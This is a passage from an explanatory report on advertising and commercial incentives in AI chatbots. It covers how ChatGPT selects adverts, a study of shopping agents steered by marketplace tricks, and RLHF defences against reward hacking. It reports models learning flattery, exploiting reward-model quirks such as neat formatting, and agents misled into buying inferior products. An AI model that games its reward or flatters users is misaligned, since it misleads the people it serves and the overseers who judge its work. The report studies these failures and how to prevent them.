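In the same announcement, OpenAI said its advertising revenue had reached an annualised $1 billion, the total if recent revenue continued for a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the figure was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, says that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, extrapolated the $3 billion from that one day, which is among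 the busiest of the year for American retailers. An annualised $3 billion is about $8 million a day. By then, OpenAI was selling adverts in about 90 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. A rate of $2 billion a year is $500 million a quarter, or 5% of the $10 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But OpenAI reportedly expects advertising to bring in $102 billion a year by 2030, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. That is 34 times the Cyber Monday rate, so the pressure to earn more from each conversation is likely to grow.

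### How OpenAI chooses an advert

OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described the system in a post on 21 October. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries. In an example from the post, reported by Search Engine Journal, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might then write "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", even though the user never connected the two subjects.

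The system uses these queries to retrieve possible adverts, filters out unsuitable ones, scores the rest, and enters the best into an auction that picks the winner and sets the price. Advertisers can suggest conversations where their products might be relevant, but they can't see the queries or insist on a particular placement. The system may also show no advert, which the post calls "an ordinary, successful outcome".

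AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the orchestrator factors in an advert's value to the advertiser only after determining that it has some value to the user. For instance, OpenAI says it wouldn't show a car-rental advert to someone who plans to drive their own car. A more relevant advert can beat the highest bid. As in Meta's auction, the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up.

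How well this protects users depends on how OpenAI measures value to them. AdExchanger mentions predicted clicks and purchases, the quality of the advertiser's web page, and the brand's popularity, but an overpriced mattress could do well on all of these.

If a user allows personalised adverts, the orchestrator also uses past conversations that OpenAI doesn't class as sensitive. Someone who once discussed hiking shoes might then see an advert for discounted shoes while asking for help with a work email. In the original US test, people who didn't want this had to opt out. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes later terms under which OpenAI asks people to opt in. Search Engine Journal adds that OpenAI won't offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area and Switzerland at first.

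OpenAI turns its written policies into classifiers to keep adverts away from sensitive conversations. It forbids adverts when someone is discussing their own mental illness but may allow them when someone is learning about mental illness in general, so the classifiers have to distinguish the two. ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute, so even a good classifier will make many mistakes. If 2% of a million requests were about the user's own mental health and the classifier missed 1% of those, 200 requests would wrongly remain eligible for adverts.

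### What the separation covers

OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the advert system has its own models and code, and that ChatGPT doesn't wait for it before answering. So the model that writes the answer is separate from the system that chooses the advert, although that system's orchestrator does read the conversation.

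Outsiders can check part of this. *How ChatGPT serves ads* captured the data that ChatGPT sent to the phones of people who had agreed to take part. Adverts arrived in the same stream as the answer but as separate units. One account received six different adverts in conversations on six topics, and each advert was related to its topic. This fits OpenAI's description, but the captured data can't show what influenced the answer before OpenAI's servers sent it.

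A better test would ask the same shopping questions from many free accounts, half of them with adverts turned off, and compare how often the answers recommended OpenAI's advertisers. If advertised brands were recommended in 30% of answers on accounts with adverts and 20% on the others, that would suggest advertising was influencing the answers. But the test couldn't detect an influence on the model itself, because both groups would use the same model.

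Such an influence could come from the metrics OpenAI uses to choose its next model. Suppose people need four messages to plan a trip with one version of ChatGPT and five with another, and OpenAI shows an advert after 20% of messages. The second version would show an average of 1.0 adverts per trip instead of 0.8, or 25% more. If OpenAI considered advertising revenue or the number of messages when deciding which version to launch, the second would have an advantage, even though neither had any information about adverts. Bing's bug increased revenue in a similar way, by making people search again. OpenAI could also come to favour a version that steers conversations towards things people can buy.

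Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's adverts, told AdExchanger that the company doesn't use adverts to keep people on ChatGPT longer. OpenAI's advertising principles include "answer independence" and putting users' trust and experience above revenue. No published record shows that advertising revenue has affected the choice of a model, so this kind of commercial distortion is only a possibility. To rule it out, OpenAI would have to disclose which metrics it uses to decide on launches, and let an auditor check that disclosure against its internal records.

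OpenAI has published little evidence about how adverts affect users. In March it said adverts had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, and in August it said those measures remained strong, but it gave no figures either time. Digiday cites estimates from the data company Apptopia that the average user's daily time on ChatGPT fell from 25.2 minutes to 20.6 between 2 March and 11 May. The data don't show that adverts caused the fall, and users may have spent less time because they got better answers.

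### Critics and competitors

A researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the adverts argued that people tell ChatGPT about things like their medical fears and religious doubts. She wrote that this creates a potential for manipulation that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" (quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). Keeping adverts out of sensitive conversations reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a conversation about shopping can also reveal that someone is anxious or short of money.

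Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* that users' trust and advertisers' interests are often incompatible, and asked whether an advice system can serve both. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Pixel Envy, argues that competition is unlikely to keep OpenAI careful, because Google search, Instagram and YouTube keep growing even though their adverts frustrate users.

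Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, are more optimistic about competition. In their model, a chatbot company should show an advert only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-run gain from answering without one. If an advert earns 2 cents but reduces expected later earnings from that user by 1.5 cents, the company should show it. If a good rival makes it easier for the user to leave and the future loss grows to 3 cents, the company should leave the advert out.

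In simulations of the model, companies that showed many adverts earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and removing the adverts later didn't fully repair the damage. The simulations aren't evidence that adverts drive users away, because that assumption is built into the model. The model also includes the assumption that people who see more adverts become more willing to pay for a subscription, which would give a company some reason to make its free version annoying.

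ChatGPT's competitors have made different choices:

- Anthropic keeps Claude free of adverts and made this a selling point in its Super Bowl commercials, in one of which a therapist breaks off from giving a client advice to promote a dating site. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* cites estimates that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Refusing adverts can evidently be good for business too.
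- Google has brought adverts into its AI products. For searches in AI Mode and AI Overviews, it gives advertisers an approximation of what the user wanted, whereas OpenAI says it doesn't plan to report prompts or inferred intent.
- Microsoft has shown adverts in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023.
- Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the adverts and posts they see on its other apps.
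- Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, tried adverts early but paused that business in the autumn of 2025, according to Digiday.

Meta's approach shows that a company can earn money from a chatbot conversation without showing an advert near it, so counting the adverts in a chatbot isn't enough to tell whether the company earns money from its conversations.

### Letting advertisers into the answer

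OpenAI puts adverts below the answer, but researchers are designing systems in which advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that recommends restaurants in a food court. The platform sets how strongly the chatbot promotes each restaurant. At zero, the chatbot leaves the restaurant out, and at the highest level it tells people they will regret eating anywhere else.

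The platform looks for the combination of strengths with the highest total value

W = V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N + V_U

where V₁ to V_N are the values of the answer to the N restaurants and V_U is its value to the user. The user therefore counts as much as any one restaurant. To see how much this matters, we can multiply V_U by a weight, λ, which is 1 in the original model.

Suppose there is only one restaurant. Leaving it out is worth 0 to the restaurant and 10 to the user, a brief mention is worth 5 to the restaurant and 9 to the user, and a hard sell is worth 9 and 3. The table shows which answer the platform would choose at three weights.

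| User's weight (λ) | Score if left out | Score for a mention | Score for a hard sell | Platform's choice | Restaurant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Hard sell | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | Mention | 1 |
| 6 | 60 | 59 | 27 | Left out | 0 |

With these numbers, the platform chooses the hard sell whenever λ is below two-thirds and leaves the restaurant out whenever λ is above 5.

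The last column follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rule, which charges each advertiser for the loss it causes everyone else. When λ is 1, a mention lowers the user's value from 10 to 9, so the restaurant pays 1 and has a net gain of 4. If it falsely claimed that a hard sell was worth 20 to it, the platform would choose the hard sell and charge 7. The restaurant's net gain would then be only 2, so it does better by telling the truth.

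But this compensation goes to the platform, not the user. Although the rule discourages restaurants from lying about what an answer is worth to them, the platform can still earn more by giving the user less weight. If it halves λ from 1 to 0.5, its income rises from 1 to 3.5 while the value to the user falls from 9 to 3.

A low weight could also be hard to spot. User satisfaction has no natural dollar value, so anyone who converts a satisfaction score into money is also choosing λ, whether they mean to or not.

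Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated food court with two restaurants and five types of customer, using language models to estimate the value of each answer. The experiments show that the method can find high-scoring settings efficiently, but they don't show whether real customers would be happy with the answers. The platform fixes its settings for an hour or a day at a time, based on the average customer, so people who particularly dislike sales talk would get the same settings as everyone else.

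### Marketplaces that steer shopping assistants

Even an assistant that carries no adverts may have to shop on a website that sells its best positions. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents that use a web browser serve their users on such sites. They built nine simulated marketplaces, including ones for groceries, holiday homes and second-hand goods.

Each of the 52 main tasks gives the agent a request with firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lightest. About 70 products are available, and exactly one meets every requirement and is best on every preference. Agents attempted each task in a neutral marketplace and in one that used eight steering methods to promote other, randomly chosen products. The products, prices and other facts were identical in both.

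The researchers tested some of the methods one at a time in the general shop, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set to low reasoning effort. Without any steering, the model always bought the best product.

| Steering method | What the marketplace does | Best product bought with this method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Puts paid products in prominent positions | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Moves favoured products up the search results and buries others | 75.0% |
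| Drip pricing | Reveals necessary costs late | 83.3% |
| Promotional framing | Shows discounts or higher reference prices | 90.0–98.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 90.0–98.3% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Says that stock is low or that a product is popular | 90.0–98.3% |
| Trust signals | Displays badges, ratings and reviews | 90.0–98.3% |
| Friction | Makes some choices harder to find or correct | 90.0–98.3% |

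With all eight methods together, the figure was 51.7%, so sponsored placement alone did most of the damage.

Across all nine marketplaces and five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the steered one. Every family did worse when steered, by 37.2 to 78.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol did best under steering, but its rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general shop with all eight methods, two smaller models did poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna never bought it.

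More reasoning helped, and at a high setting GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of attempts in the steered general shop. Li and colleagues then gave it a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. It still found the best product 90.0% of the time without steering, but with steering it failed in all 50 attempts and never looked beyond the first page.

Agents were slow to find the better products, and a prominent position also affected how they judged a product. In one experiment, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. When it was in its normal position, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times.

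The main comparison is a stress test, since few real shops would use all eight methods at full strength on every search. It also counts a purchase as a failure even if the product was almost as good as the best one. In the Trivago case, most of the top offers were within 1% of the lowest price, and a similar scoring rule would have counted many of them as failures. The study didn't include human shoppers, so it doesn't show that people would do better by shopping for themselves.

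Li and colleagues prevented many of the failures by having the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and giving it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched widely enough and settled the important facts. This raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score in the general shop from 11.7% to 66.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in the large catalogue from zero to 80.0%. When the agents were only told to behave this way, they scored 30.0% and 13.3%. The full method took Terra 2.6 times as long, however, and it hardly helped a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, until the researchers trained that model to use it.

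The agents in these experiments had no sponsors of their own. A company that earned a commission on purchases could instruct its assistant to prefer certain shops, and CAVEAT doesn't test how models respond to such instructions. A checking tool would offer little protection in that case, because the company with the conflict of interest would also control the tool.

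## 2022 to 2026: training rewards that are harder to distort

A company with a conflict of interest can misuse the tools for training a chatbot, just as it can misuse a tool that checks its shopping assistant. Developers have several ways to stop a chatbot from exploiting errors in its reward signal, but these methods work equally well whether the signal represents user welfare or sales.

### Limiting how far the model moves

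Developers often penalise a chatbot for drifting away from its starting version, known as the reference model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the formula

total reward = r − λ × KL

where r is the reward model's score, KL is the divergence from the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If training continued until the total reward stopped rising, it would multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference between their scores. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a candid one 80% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. Flattery would rise to 29% with λ = 1 and to 97% with λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces the damage but holds back good changes just as much.

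Anthropic set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, at only 0.001. The KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, which is about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance that a rater prefers an answer. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise found it no better than stopping training early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it leaves the faulty reward unchanged.

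*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to the reference model during training on stored examples led it to exploit the reward more when it later trained on its own new answers.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as maths problems with known answers. They propose instead penalising how sharply the expected reward changes when the chatbot's parameters change slightly. Their idea is that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk, such as particular formatting that confuses a judge, while a real improvement remains after small parameter changes. This worked better than the KL penalty in their experiments, but they don't show that it avoids errors that cover a wide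 range of answers, such as a reward model's preference for flattery in almost any wording.

Developers can also update the reward model as the chatbot changes, since an older one might predict annotators' choices less accurately. Nie and colleagues report that, for Meta's AI characters, a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.2% of October's, when guessing would have scored 50%. Adding the October data raised agreement on October's pairs to 72.1%. New comparisons make the reward model better at predicting what annotators prefer, but they don't help if those preferences are wrong.

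### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it is harder for a chatbot to exploit all of them at once. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are pessimistic, since they mark an answer down when the models' scores differ. The table applies all three methods to invented scores from three models, with a variance multiple of 1.

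| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Oddly formatted | 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

One model scores the oddly formatted answer far too highly. Averaging still ranks that answer above the candid one, while both pessimistic methods rank it last. The flattering answer ranks first under every method because all three models give it a high score.

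Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared mistakes matter. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 and fifty are worth 1.96. No number of models would be worth more than two.

More optimisation can easily cancel this benefit. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab's limit on the resulting error grows with the square root of ln K. Using five such models instead of one lowers the limit by 23%, but choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 raises it by 73%. Doing both raises it by 34%.

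Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality. Because an outside measure has its own errors, they suggest using two that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

### Watching a score that training doesn't use

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained chatbots against one model and used the other only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but the held-out model's scores later fell behind.

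In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a more serious split between AI judges. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44.

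The example below uses invented scores. Both reward models start at zero and use the same scale, and the last column shows the benefit to users if both models also overrate flattery.

| Training step | Training model's score | Held-out model's score | Gap | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
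| 400 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The gap between the two scores widens from the start, since training always picks up some of the reward model's errors. The held-out score still improves until step 300, so a widening gap alone isn't a reason to stop. The clearer warning comes at step 400, when the reward model's score rises and the held-out score falls. A developer who waited for a second fall would stop at step 500 and go back to the version from step 300.

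That would avoid the worst outcome, but users would have been better off with the version from step 200. The gap doesn't reflect the flattery error, because both models make it. A gap between two scores can still expose errors that the scores don't share. Meta's failed version 12 had a high win rate on users' conversations but a low one on internal conversations, and the company then set a 65% ceiling on win rates.

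The size of the gap means little by itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that rescaling either score changes the gap, so developers should report both scores as well as the gap. A stricter judge also creates a constant gap even when nothing is going wrong.

Developers need this check even if they tested the reward model before training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that scored similarly on standard benchmarks. When developers trained a chatbot against either one, the reward rose steadily, but the chatbot's measured abilities improved with one and collapsed with the other.

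*EvalStop* (2026) proposes automatically ending a training run when its score on an outside evaluation falls several times in a row. In simulations, the rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early. It can't detect harm that the outside evaluation doesn't measure.

### Asking people after they know what happened

A held-out judge, like the training judge, usually rates an answer before its consequences are known. For example, a user may give a chatbot five stars after it says that a television has 8K resolution, then discover that the television doesn't.

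In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight simulation, which delays the rating until the outcome has been simulated. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who decides what to buy. Another language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the shopper needed, and a simulated evaluator then rates the advice. The outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating.

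The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, asked the chatbot about three products, and bought one or none. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement as −1. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have met the requirement scored 0.8.

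| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result for the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that counted only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots, although one left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

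This is strong evidence, but only about a simple kind of advice. Each shopper had a clear requirement, and the researchers could say for certain whether the product met it. Nobody can judge advice about leaving a partner with that certainty, and a simulator might repeat the chatbot's assumptions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Even people's hindsight about real outcomes can be wrong, since many Claude users who acted on a false belief still held it afterwards.

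### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely available, optional chatbot mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

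One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but hearing it for weeks could stop the person from facing the truth, and a rater who sees only one reply would miss that.

They suggest three kinds of reward, which differ in cost:

- The cheapest looks for signs in each reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to show that these signs predict better lives.
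- A more expensive option trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part, and uses the prediction as a reward.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by what happened later, such as whether the person regretted a decision.

Later outcomes are hard to use because they arrive slowly and don't show which reply mattered. If someone exchanges 40 messages with a chatbot and reports feeling worse three weeks later, the cause could be one bad answer, all the answers together, or something else. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest using voluntary follow-up surveys to evaluate chatbots first, and training on the surveys only after researchers have validated them.

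The proposal has no experimental support. Critics could object that follow-ups invade privacy and that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode would be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also argue that a better interface would not be enough, because a model trained for quick approval would continue to undermine it.

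### Keeping approval out of the reward

A developer could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only to evaluate finished models, instead of finding a better reward. The clicks would then be a more independent check than they were for the GPT-4o update. Meta partly did this by keeping predictions of users' behaviour out of reinforcement learning.

A company that evaluates versions of a model by their ratings and always launches the best-rated one is also optimising for ratings, but much more weakly than if it trained on them. Choosing one of ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about what users like, while training can use millions of separate ratings. But if the company repeats the choice every month and builds each version on the last winner, its models could still drift towards flattery.

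Developers also need something to train on instead of clicks. One option is to write a specification of how the chatbot should behave and have human or AI judges assess each answer against it. The specification can include a rule that judges mark down flattery even when they enjoy it.

Models can exploit written rules too. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the judges used a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. Many criteria were general, such as "well-organized". A model can learn to satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

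Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the reward. All answers to the same question are graded on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and still fell 16.4 points when about half the criteria were left out.

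Leaving out criteria at random works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and leaving them out together.

### Tests that can stop a launch

A specification has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI learned this from the GPT-4o update and promised to add launch tests for sycophancy.

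In one possible test, the company describes a dispute to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If the chatbot tells both people that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one answer is mistaken. Suppose the current model does this in 12% of 1,000 disputes and the new one in 18%. The 6-point difference is nearly four times the sampling error of about 1.6 points. If the company had agreed beforehand to block any model that raised the rate by more than 3 points, it would have to hold the new one back, however well it did in A/B tests.

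Developers can look for sycophancy even earlier, in the reward model itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests reward models by scoring a balanced set of answers to each prompt and counting the prompts on which the scores favour sycophancy. Before training a chatbot, a developer could reject a reward model that fails this test.

A fixed test loses value if developers train on similar examples. It can also miss harm that affects only a few people, as standard tests did with the models that Williams and colleagues trained. Anderson and colleagues recommend longer conversations, repeating the same scenarios after every major update, and comparing how the chatbot treats different groups. The rule also has to bind the people who want to launch, or they can overrule it, as OpenAI overruled its testers.

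### When the target itself is wrong

Most of these methods make a reward measure the company's chosen target more accurately, which can make things worse if the target is a bad one.

Suppose a company rewards answers for bringing users back the next day. A complete answer brings back 40% of users, and an incomplete one brings back 50%. If the reward model's prediction for each answer is typically off by 10 percentage points, with independent, bell-shaped errors, it will score the incomplete answer higher 76% of the time. A better reward model, typically off by only 2 points, will score the incomplete answer higher more than 99.9% of the time.

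In Meta's work on AI characters, these safeguards made training more reliable, but its goal was still commercial: engagement. Nie and colleagues used a KL penalty, two types of preference model, regular retraining, and separate conversations for training and evaluation. They also removed comparisons between replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't treat these features as signs of quality.

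Hindsight and well-being rewards come closer to changing what a system is trained to achieve, but a company can also adapt them to suit its own interests. A retailer could simulate whether a customer keeps a television instead of whether it was a good buy, and making returns difficult would then raise the score.

### Who chooses the target, and who can check

People outside the training team often choose the target. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT reportedly set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. In 2020, Facebook's rule was that a fix for harmful content could launch only if it didn't reduce engagement much. A company that put users first could reverse that rule and allow changes that increased return visits only if they didn't increase regret. The person enforcing this rule would need the power to block a launch and a salary that didn't depend on growth.

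Companies can also separate the people who train models from those responsible for revenue. OpenAI's separate advertising system keeps advertisers' bids away from the model that writes answers. But Google's search and advertising teams were separate in 2019, and revenue still influenced the search team through its targets. Effective separation would have to cover targets, bonuses and launch decisions as well as data. Even then, the executives above both teams could choose a model because it earned more.

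Publishing the metrics would let outsiders see what a company is aiming for. Meta partly did this in its 2026 paper on AI characters. Anderson and colleagues want companies to state whether they design each chatbot mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to publish regular summaries of how readily the chatbot agrees with users. A company can honestly disclose a bad target, as Meta's paper shows, but the disclosure gives users and regulators something specific to object to.

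An outside auditor could check whether the company really uses its published target, but only with good records. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to treat rubrics, judges' instructions, thresholds and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward, and to save each version of them with the reward model. Without this history, an auditor could miss a temporary change, much as Facebook's emergency measures complicated the academic study of its feed in 2020.

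The auditor would also need the results for versions that the company rejected. Suppose one candidate increases return visits by 2% and the share of users with regrets by one percentage point, while another increases return visits by 1% and lowers that share by one point. If the company launches the first, it has prioritized extra visits over reducing users' regrets, regardless of its published principles. An auditor who saw only the launched version's results would not know that the company had rejected a better option for users.
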